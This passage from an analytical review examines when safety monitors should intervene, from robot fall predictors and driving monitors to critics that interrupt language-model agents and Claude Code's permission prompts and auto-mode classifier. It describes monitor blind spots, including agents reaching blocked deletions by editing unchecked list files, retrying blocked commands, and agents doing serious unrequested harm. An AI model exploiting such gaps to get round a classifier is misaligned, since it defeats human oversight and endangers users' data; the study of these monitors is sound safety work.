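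Ju and colleagues chose the 20% setting so that VAPS would interrupt at most 1% of the runs in which the robot would have stayed upright. A setting of 30% would intervene sooner and leave more time to land, but it would interrupt more flips that were going to succeed. With false positives capped at 1%, VAPS gave an average warning of 0.42 seconds, compared with 0.21 to 0.32 seconds for versions of an earlier predictor.

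Ju and colleagues then disturbed a simulated robot at random during front flips.

| Fallbacks available | Flips completed | Runs with a fall | Runs with a blow to the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 37.9% | 27.7% |
| Landing on feet | 59.6% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Protective fall | 59.6% | 40.4% | 2.0% |
| Both | 59.6% | 26.1% | 1.6% |

With its threshold at 20%, VAPS with both fallbacks prevented about ten blows to the head for each completed flip it gave up. At 1%, it completed as many flips as the unprotected robot and had blows to the head in about 4.6% of runs. Raising the threshold from 1% to 20% prevented three more blows per 100 runs and gave up 2.5 flips, or about 1.2 blows prevented per flip lost. That may still be a good trade for an expensive robot, but it is much worse than the average of ten.

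About 4% of the flips that would have succeeded were also given up, well above the 1% cap, which applied to a separate set of stable runs. A cap on false positives holds only under conditions like those used to set it.

Compared with always trying to land on its feet, the full system at the 87% setting had about 19 more falls and three or four fewer blows to the head per 100 runs. This trade makes sense only if a blow to the head does more than five times as much damage as an additional fall.

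On a real humanoid, the predictor correctly classified all 13 side flips, eight successful and five failed. Eight successful flips are far too few to confirm a false-positive rate of 1%. In 18 trials of the full system, the chosen behaviour achieved its aim 15 times, but the researchers had raised the 20% setting to 30% to produce more handovers.

### How far to look ahead

Designers must also choose how far ahead a monitor predicts. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated cars whose planning software sometimes gave faulty commands, such as to skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted area. Their monitor predicts the results of each command several steps ahead and rejects it if any predicted step is unsafe or makes the trip impossible to complete. A fallback then slows the car and keeps it in its lane. In the main comparison,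 with 108 runs per method, the monitor raised the share of successful trips from 44% to 73%.

Tsai and Hariri varied the number of steps and also counted false positives on trips without faults.

| Steps ahead | Trips completed, with faults | Fallbacks per trip, with faults | Good commands rejected, no faults | Trips completed, no faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 16.8 | 1% | 83% |
| 2 | 54% | 15.4 | 2% | 67% |
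| 4 | 72% | 5.2 | 8% | 83% |
| 6 | 73% | 5.5 | 11% | 67% |
| 8 | 73% | 5.5 | 2% | 100% |

A monitor that looked only one or two steps ahead intervened about three times as often on faulty trips and still saved fewer of them. It detected problems so late that one fallback was rarely enough. Intervening earlier can therefore reduce the total number of interventions.

The false-positive rate rises from 1% to 11% as the monitor looks further ahead, as expected when predictions become less certain, and then drops to 2% at eight steps. The drop is probably due to chance. Every completion rate in the last column is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests that each row covers only about six trips, so one unusual trip could change a row's figures a lot. Tsai and Hariri recommend four steps, but their figures for eight are at least as good. The table supports looking at least four steps ahead, but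 it doesn't show which of the longer settings is best.

Thirty faulty trips still failed with the monitor on. The fallback had been active in all of them but was not enough, and dense traffic contributed to 21 of the failures. As with the robots in Recovery RL, a better fallback would probably help more than a different threshold.

### Asking less and less often

A robot that learns from its supervisor should need less help over time. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines whether it can safely ask less often when a single mistake may be irreversible. In the paper's model, an agent faces a new situation at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of survival is the product of these probabilities over all steps. The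 agent never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor. Its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own.

Their first result is that, without further assumptions, any agent whose rate of requests falls toward zero can face a world where it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would always have avoided one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own correct action. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a slight risk, but over enough steps a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

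The second, positive result is that both the regret and the rate of requests can fall toward zero as the number of steps grows, if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. The algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor. It requests help at random to update these weights. It also requests help whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take. The random requests make mistakes rare, and the distance rule limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

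The distance limit must be lower for an agent that will run for longer. If the agent is planned to run for T steps and n numbers describe a situation, the limit is T raised to the power −2/(2n + 1). With n = 1, it is 0.01 for a thousand steps and 0.0001 for a million. The agent's rate of requests can still fall, because more and more situations lie close to one it has already asked about.

The rate of asking can fall extremely slowly as runs get longer. The algorithm asks at random with probability T^(−1/(4n + 2)), where T is the number of steps in the run. With n = 1, it asks on 32% of steps in a run of a thousand steps and 10% in a run of a million. With n = 10, it still asks on 72% of steps in a run of a million. The theorem shows that safe independence is possible in principle, but this algorithm would be of little use to a robot with dozens of sensors.

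The guarantee also depends on several assumptions. Advice about one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. The agent must know what kinds of policy the mentor might follow. The mentor must be almost always safe, since the agent only learns to match them. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications without such a mentor. The mentor must follow a fixed policy and answer every request before the agent acts. A supervisor who tires of requests or has a queue of other robots to help does not meet that condition.

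*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards in environments where some actions have permanent effects. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the mentor, who may be too expensive at scale, and lets the agent decline to act when a situation looks unfamiliar. This works when doing nothing is safe, as it is for a robot arm that can stand still but not for a car that has stopped in the path of an ambulance.

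## Critics that interrupt language-model agents

A language-model agent works through a task in steps, such as searching the web, reading a result and searching again. An early mistake can make all the later steps fail, so some developers add a critic, a second model that monitors the agent during the run and interrupts when it predicts failure. Interrupting can rescue a failing run, but it can also cause a run that was going well to fail.

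### Rescued and spoiled runs

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, sort tasks by how the agent does alone and with a critic.

| | Fails with the critic | Succeeds with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fails alone | No change | Recovery |
| Succeeds alone | Disruption | No change |

Here r is the recovery rate, the share of failing runs that the critic rescues, and d is the disruption rate, the share of succeeding runs that it spoils. If the agent alone fails on a share p of its tasks, adding the critic changes the success rate by

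pr − (1 − p)d

This is positive when

p > d / (r + d)

The condition is the general break-even rule, p > C/(C + rL), with a missed failure and a spoiled success treated as equally bad. A missed failure loses one task, so L = 1. Adding the critic to a run that would have succeeded loses one task with probability d, so C averages d.

In one set of 100 questions, the agent Qwen-3-8B answered 58 correctly by itself. The critic turned 7 of the 42 failures into successes and 11 of the 58 successes into failures. That makes r 17% and d 19%, so the critic would have helped only if the agent failed on more than 53% of questions. It failed on 42%, and with the critic it answered four fewer questions correctly.

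### An accurate critic that does harm

Vasudev and colleagues trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters as the critic, using 7,636 steps from earlier runs, each labelled with whether the run eventually succeeded. On new tasks its area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.94, so it ranked a failing run's step as riskier than a successful run's about 94% of the time. When the critic's estimated chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The system could intervene up to three times per task.

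The table shows success rates for the version that undid actions and used the critic's raw probabilities. HotPotQA's questions require combining several facts, GAIA has harder assistant tasks, and ALFWorld simulates household chores in text.

| Agent | HotPotQA, alone → with critic | GAIA, alone → with critic | ALFWorld, alone → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% → 53% | 19% → 15% | 6% → 8% |
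| GLM-4.7 | 70% → 70% | 34% → 23% | 15% → 16% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64% → 38% | 47% → 13% | 16% → 17% |

On HotPotQA, all the disruptions came from interruptions in the agent's first two steps, when it already had the right answer. One agent, asked which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, had the right answer immediately. The critic interrupted, the agent started searching, the critic interrupted the search too, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With the critic on, the share of HotPotQA questions that MiniMax-M2.1 left unanswered rose from 3% to 46%.

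A high AUROC doesn't rule this out, because it measures how well the scores rank runs, not how often they pass 60%. In the set of 100 questions described above, the critic intervened at least three times on 78, although the agent would have failed on only 42. At least 36 of the 58 runs that would have succeeded were therefore interrupted at least three times.

### Why a higher threshold did not help

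The obvious remedy is to require stronger evidence before the critic interrupts. Vasudev and colleagues tried six thresholds with Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, where the model succeeded 57% of the time without the critic.

| Predicted chance of failure that triggers the critic | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 51% | 43% | 51% | 54% | 52% | 48% |

With 100 questions, differences of a few points, including the one between 54% and 57%, could be due to chance. But no setting beat the 57% scored without a critic, and a threshold so high that the critic never acted would only match it.

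A threshold determines which runs are interrupted, but it can't change how the agent reacts. Even a critic that interrupted only the runs that were going to fail would have raised success from 57% to only about 65%, because the agent recovered in fewer than one in five of them. The critic's choice of when to interrupt also made little difference. Success was 51% with the critic at its usual threshold and 49% with equally frequent random interruptions.

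A higher threshold may also select runs that no intervention can save, since those may be the runs most certain to fail. The break-even rule doesn't account for this because it treats r as the same for every case. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this on ALFWorld in *Calibration Is Not Control* by replaying runs to the same point and trying each option from there. Among points with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over to an expert was the best choice in 46% of cases and giving up was best in 48%. The two kinds of point were mixed along the risk scale, so no risk threshold could separate them.

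Correcting the probabilities doesn't help either, because a correction that keeps the scores in the same order doesn't change which groups of runs a threshold can select. In one test, Zhang and colleagues reduced a confidence score's calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 without improving the decisions based on it. Training the monitor to predict the payoff from intervening, instead of the chance of failure, did help. With the same inputs and the same kind of model, it reduced the average loss compared with the best choice from 0.51 to 0.09.

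They then tested a related controller on 300 new tasks, with the stronger model GPT-5.4 taking over when called. This controller handed over 35% of the tasks and succeeded on 45%, while one based on failure risk handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. On HotPotQA, however, where the intervention was different and had the same model check its own answer, the improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance. Lost causes are therefore only a possible explanation for the results of Vasudev and colleagues.

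### A pilot with 50 tasks

Since r and d depend on the agent and the kind of task, Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring them on 50 to 100 tasks before switching a critic on. In their 50-task ALFWorld pilot, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the break-even failure rate was 82%. Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, so the critic was expected to help. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best version, which added warnings, raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

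The prediction was right, but the pilot provided little evidence for it. The pilot's percentages match 150 runs, or three per task, in which the critic rescued 16 and spoiled 9. If the critic made no difference, a split at least that favourable would still occur about one time in nine. The estimate of d comes from only 16 successful runs, so the true rate could plausibly be from 30% to 80%, which would put the break-even point between 71% and 87%. The full test's gain of 2.8 points is also smaller than the 4 points it could reliably detect. A pilot of this size can reveal a collapse like MiniMax-M2.1's, but it can't show whether a critic helps or hurts when the effect is small.

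A pilot's result also applies only to the agent it tested. The 89% failure rate came from a small model that was allowed 15 actions. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the somewhat larger Qwen3-14B completed 81% of a set of ALFWorld tasks when allowed up to 64 actions. For an agent that fails 19% of the time, a critic with the pilot's r and d would do clear harm.

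### When a failure costs more than a spoiled task

These benchmarks count every failure alike, so a wrong trivia answer weighs as much as a spoiled success. Suppose instead that a missed failure costs 100 times as much as a spoiled task. The condition becomes

p > d / (100r + d)

| Qwen-3-8B | Failure rate | Break-even, equal costs | Break-even, failure 100 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, 100 questions | 42% | 53% | 1.1% |
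| ALFWorld pilot | 89% | 82% | 4.5% |

If one rescue is worth 100 spoiled tasks, the critic does more good than harm on HotPotQA, where it rescued seven tasks and spoiled 11. The result would probably reverse even for MiniMax-M2.1, because a perfectly targeted critic rescued about four of its runs per 100 questions, which would outweigh a loss of about 30 successes.

But this calculation counts every failure as serious. If only one run in 1,000 would end in serious harm, p is 0.1%, which is below both of the new break-even points, so the critic is again not worth using. With the pilot's r and d, the harm would have to be about 4,700 times as bad as a spoiled task for the critic to be worth using. A check that blocks dangerous commands deals with rare events of this kind, so it needs a much lower disruption rate than these critics had.

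The calculation also assumes that a spoiled run ends harmlessly. If an interruption confuses an agent into deleting the wrong file, it does as much harm as a miss, and the equal-cost condition applies again. Xiao and colleagues instead built a system that counts the risk of spoiling a run twice as heavily as the chance of rescuing one when it decides whether an agent should look at its surroundings again. Across 300 test runs, many with deliberately outdated or missing information, it rescued 11 and spoiled 2.

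### The same alarms with a better response

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) kept the alarms fixed and varied what happened after an alarm. The agent, Qwen3.6-27B, tried to fix bugs in real software projects and succeeded in 66.6% of runs. A small monitor stopped runs that seemed likely to fail. At the threshold used, it also stopped about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. The agent then started again, either from scratch or with its earlier edits available to use or ignore. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages, for 500 runs on 100 tasks.

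| Response to an alarm | Failing runs rescued | Succeeding runs spoiled | Break-even failure rate | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start from scratch | 23 of 167 | 22 of 333 | 32% | +0.2 points |
| Start again with earlier edits available | 33 of 167 | 7 of 333 | 10% | +5.2 points |

The agent failed 33% of the time, so the first method barely broke even and the second was clearly worthwhile. However, the second used 44% more computation than running without a monitor, compared with 18% more for the first. Most of the difference came from false positives. An agent on the right track could continue from its own edits and finish.

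Written advice was riskier. Wang and colleagues also tried an existing method in which a stronger model comments on the agent's mistakes as it works. It raised a weaker agent's success rate from 48% to 52% but lowered Qwen3.6-27B's from 67% to 63%, so interruptions can harm more than just the smallest models.

### A reminder before a takeover

*SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that monitors a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering, for two problems. The model may overthink, rechecking an answer it has already confirmed, or it may try to answer a question despite recognizing that necessary information is missing. The system starts with an intervention that the model can ignore.

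About every 256 tokens (word fragments), the reasoning pauses, and a fast monitor called Jev estimates the probability q that a one-sentence description of the problem fits the text so far. SOMA converts q to log-odds and adds it to a running score S, which cannot fall below zero:

S ← max{0, S + ln(q / (1 − q))}

A probability above 50% raises the score S, and one below 50% lowers it. When S first rises above zero, SOMA inserts a reminder to consider whether the model is repeating itself, and resets S to zero. If S later reaches a threshold h, SOMA ends the reasoning and makes the model answer or decline the question. If S falls back to zero first, the episode ends.

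In one case, the question asked for the value of a fraction but left out the last term of a sum. Jev's first estimate was 63%, which triggered a reminder. The next three were 85%, 88% and 94%, which raised S to 1.73, then 3.73, then 6.48, and the last of these exceeded the threshold of 4. The model declined to answer after 1,392 tokens. Without SOMA, it noticed the omission, assumed a value and gave a definite answer after 6,148 tokens.

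Qian and colleagues set the threshold h separately for each model and problem, using 200 practice questions. For each candidate threshold they counted the answers that SOMA turned from right to wrong, including needless refusals, and chose the lowest threshold with the smallest count. A threshold that spoiled one more answer than another would therefore be rejected even if it corrected ten more. The chosen thresholds spoiled only one to three answers, so a single question could change h.

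On overthinking, SOMA cut token use by 36% for Qwen3-8B and by 16% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with slightly higher average accuracy for both. The results on unanswerable questions show a clearer trade-off.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined, without → with SOMA | Answerable questions answered correctly, without → with SOMA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.5% → 87.2% | 88.7% → 84.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.2% → 59.4% | 82.4% → 80.7% |

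Half of the test questions were unanswerable, probably a far larger share than most users ask. If both kinds of error are equally bad, SOMA improves Qwen3-8B's results only when more than about 19% of questions are unanswerable. For the other model, the figure is about 7%.

The reminders contributed less than the design would lead one to expect. On a subset of the tests, reminders alone cut Qwen3-8B's tokens on overthinking by 16% without reducing accuracy, but they hardly changed how often either model declined unanswerable questions. A version that took over without a reminder did about as well as the full system on those questions. On overthinking, it cut Qwen3-8B's tokens by 22%, compared with 42% for the full system, but its accuracy was 1.6 points higher.

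Waiting for evidence to accumulate protects against a single mistaken reading, but not against a mistake the monitor repeats, because adding log-odds treats each reading as new evidence even though successive readings cover much of the same text. In one false refusal, five estimates between 66% and 72% added up to 4.15, just over the threshold. If the readings had been independent, that total would mean odds of about 63 to 1. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a similar running total to decide when to stop a coding agent, and derive a limit on false positives that doesn't require the agent's runs to be independent. In their test, the method saved 34% of tokens but stopped 14% of the runs that would have succeeded. Stopped runs don't restart, so the method is worthwhile only if the tokens saved justify losing those successes.

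SOMA also depends on Jev giving real problems a probability above 50%. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), Jev ranked attempts to hijack a model with hidden instructions very well, with an AUROC of 0.982, but gave only half of them a probability above 50%. If Jev underrates SOMA's problems in the same way, a real problem lowers the score, and adjusting h can't correct that. In *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), Jev's accuracy on one task varied across a range of 24 points when the same rule was rephrased, but Qian and colleagues tested only one description of each problem.

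## Permission prompts and automatic blocking in Claude Code

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the programmer for permission before nearly every command or edit, so its intervention threshold is about as low as possible. The programmer may face hundreds of requests a day and, after enough harmless ones, may start approving them without reading. This habit is known as approval fatigue and resembles alarm fatigue among nurses.

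Anthropic has since moved most users to auto mode, in which a classifier model decides which actions to permit or block instead of the user. Auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been the built-in starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283.

### What approval rates can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex.

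The 97% is weak evidence by itself. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a careful user who rejected exactly the dangerous ones would still approve 99.9%. The 39% shows that users are willing to refuse, but a plan gives them more reasons to, since even a harmless plan may solve the wrong problem. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent works. Of these, 65% named a misunderstood task or wrong direction, 54% a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% a risky or destructive command.

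In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. We therefore can't use the approval rates for commands and plans to compare how much attention users pay to each without knowing how many of the approved commands were dangerous.

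Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts are a burden. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. These users lose the warnings they need along with the unnecessary ones.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Reviewing the code does not make up for approving actions without close review, since a command can delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the code.

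Even an attentive user may be unable to judge a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine whatever the script contains.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic directly tested attention to permission prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands. The counts below are derived from Anthropic's figures.

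| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier stopped 937, or 89%. Together they would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier alone. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still missed 11%.

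Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. In the break-even rule, r for a prompt is roughly the chance that the person rejects a dangerous command, so this fall more than triples the probability of danger needed to justify asking. But fatigue during the session can't be the main problem, because testers approved most dangerous commands even at the start. They may have picked up the habit of approving prompts in earlier work. The fall may partly reflect differences between testers, if those who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked through fastest.

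The experiment has other limits. Anthropic ran it and benefits from the result. The testers worked on projects that weren't their own, so they had little to lose by approving, although knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful. Each session contained only one planted command, so the study can't show whether people become more alert after catching one. It also measured only whether testers rejected the planted command, not whether they approved harmless ones, so a tester who rejected every prompt would have scored 100%.

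People did much better in a study where unwanted actions were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants whose approval was needed for every action blocked 59.6% of these unwanted actions. The high base rate may have kept them alert, but the plain-language descriptions and small number of prompts may also have helped.

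For another 44 participants, a model approved eight harmless actions automatically and left the other ten for them to decide. They blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, so cutting the number of prompts by almost half did not make people stricter. That may be because 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studies how people review agents' code changes over a longer period. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably, 65% came to approve more and 35% less.

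If reviewers tire enough, asking them about every action can be less safe than asking about only some. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. In a set of 125 actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through when the system asked about 64% of the set, and 57% got through when it asked about all of it. The simulation can't show where a real threshold should be, because its result follows from the assumed fatigue and the real testers started at 17% reliability, not 100%.

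### Two stages with different thresholds

In auto mode, actions that only read or search files run without a classifier check. So do edits inside the project folder, which programmers can usually undo with version control. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a wrong decision, or the results of earlier actions, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

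The check has two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model processes the same information again with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic tested the filter alone and then both stages together.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
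|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In every 10,000 harmless calls, the fast filter flags about 850, and the second stage clears all but about 40 of them. The filter can have a very low threshold because a flag uses only a little computing time. The doctors in Pauker and Kassirer's model similarly order a test when a patient's diagnosis is uncertain.

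The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the false-positive rate. It comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The two stages differ by only about five misses. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those.

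Suppose, for illustration, that 50 calls in 100,000 are dangerous. The fast filter alone would stop about 47 of them, along with about 8,500 harmless calls. Both stages together would stop about 42 dangerous calls and 400 harmless ones, so roughly one blocked call in eleven would be dangerous. The second stage therefore avoids about 1,600 false positives for each additional dangerous call it lets through. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm a false positive does.

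In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) does not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

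### What a false positive costs here

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. The same model continues the task, whereas some other safeguards switch to a weaker model. A needless block therefore usually results in one retry. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission, or stops if it is an automated run with no user to ask.

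The second stage is valuable mainly because it saves the user's attention. Frequent blocks would soon involve the user again. With the fast filter alone, the false-positive rate is 8.5%, and a session reaches 20 false blocks after about 235 harmless calls on average. With the second stage, the rate is 0.4% and the average is about 5,000 calls. The agent's lost time alone seems too small to justify the second stage. If a retry takes ten seconds, the 1,600 false positives in the invented example take about four and a half hours, and losing a production database would be far worse.

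These figures assume that false positives are independent, which they often aren't. An agent that needs a command may try it again after a block, and the classifier is likely to block it again. Three blocks in a row can thus come from a single error. It makes sense to call a person at that point, because a retry won't help.

Retrying also gives a harmful action more chances. If an agent tried three different ways to cause the same harm, each with an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. Anthropic counters this with the instruction not to work around a block and with the limit of three. It has also designed the classifier never to approve some actions in auto mode, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service, which amounts to a separate, much lower threshold for harm that can't be undone.

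*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), published on Anthropic's website, reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. At Gusto, a software company, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Vorwerck treats as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one block. The share of sessions with a block therefore can't show how many of the blocks were needed.

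One of Gusto's engineers still switches off auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. This fits the break-even rule, but checking by hand works only if the person reads the prompts, which is more likely during a short, risky task than throughout a working day.

### Harm in real sessions

The tester experiment used planted commands, so Anthropic also looked at harm in real use. It examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent had done serious harm (7 or above) that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

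These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the comparison depends on how often the safety systems flag harmless sessions in each mode. Suppose there are 100,000 sessions in each mode, 24 of them involve serious harm, and the systems flag all 24. If the systems flag 381 sessions in total in manual mode and 1,000 in auto mode, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm is equally common in both.

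Users also choose their mode. If more of them, like the Gusto engineer, switch to manual approval for live systems, manual sessions will include more opportunities for serious harm. The direction of the result agrees with the tester experiment, but the size of the difference is weak evidence of how much harm auto mode prevents.

### Why AmPermBench found more misses

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently and found far more errors. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests in four kinds of task: deleting old branches of code, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The researchers varied how clearly each request stated what the agent should change, and placed permitted targets next to similar forbidden ones. They then judged each of the agent's 253 attempts to change something.

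| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| 160 that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| 93 file edits that it did not check | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The unchecked edits explain part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17%. The test environments stored lists of jobs and files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the list instead, which had the same effect but bypassed the classifier. Anthropic exempts such edits because programmers can review and undo them, but that is less true when the file controls a running system. Changing the classifier's threshold would not affect these 51 misses.

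Even among the actions it checked, the classifier missed 70% of the unsafe ones, well above the 9–30% range for Anthropic's figure. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the two studies measured different things. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that somebody had noticed and objected to in real work. Ji and colleagues counted an action as unsafe if it affected anything outside the permitted set, however small the damage. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel an old job for ticket 4812 when a colleague has a job with almost the same name. If the classifier lets the agent cancel the colleague's job, that counts as a miss, although the command looks as routine as the correct one.

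The classifier also doesn't receive the results of the agent's searches, so in these cases it often lacks the information to identify a job's owner. Ji and colleagues say their figure does not contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately tested the boundary of what the user had authorized. But the two figures still differed when requests were worded more clearly. Auto mode allowed 81% of unsafe actions when the request was an explicit command and 88% when it was vaguest, with no steady trend in between.

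The benchmark's false-positive rate is also much higher than 0.4%, partly because safe and unsafe targets were so similar. Retries also raised the rate. Thirteen of the 22 false positives came from restarting services, where the agent often retried blocked commands and the classifier blocked them again.

When a request involved a live system instead of a test system, the classifier became stricter. Its miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, but its false-positive rate rose from 9% to 35%, so it blocked many more safe actions for a modest gain in safety. Overall, the agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely in auto mode and 38 with no permission checks, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

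The study has limits. Its tasks were artificial, and file deletion alone accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, though the miss rate is still 64% without it. Another model labeled the actions, and its labels matched a human reviewer's on 44 of 50. The results describe auto mode as of April 2026, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, partly in response to attacks by outside testers.

### Checking what a command does

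If the classifier lacks the information it needs, a stricter threshold will mostly add false positives. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the command `make clean`, which programmers use to delete temporary files. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so the same command might remove only temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another.

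The Caper system first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and records what changes. A model then compares the changes with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, the system restores the earlier state and gives the agent a reason.

The researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file, and paired each with a safe version that used the same request and command.

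| Method | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe versions with a false block |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model without the observed effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper's model with the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Caper's model reduced both missed harm and wrongly blocked safe versions when it used the observed effects. Without them, it prevented more harm than auto mode only by blocking most of the safe versions too.

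The researchers used another company's model as auto mode's classifier, so the figures for auto mode don't measure the product as Anthropic ships it. They also designed these tasks so that the command would not reveal the harm. On a separate benchmark, where the harm was not always hidden, replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code made a smaller difference, reducing harmful outcomes from 14.8% to 10.0%.

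Running a command before approving it added only about half a second to each permitted command, but doing so is safe only if the system can undo everything the command does. Caper can restore a deleted file but can't recall data that has left the computer, so it cuts off network access during the trial run.

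## Switching to a weaker model: the Claude Fable 5 safeguards

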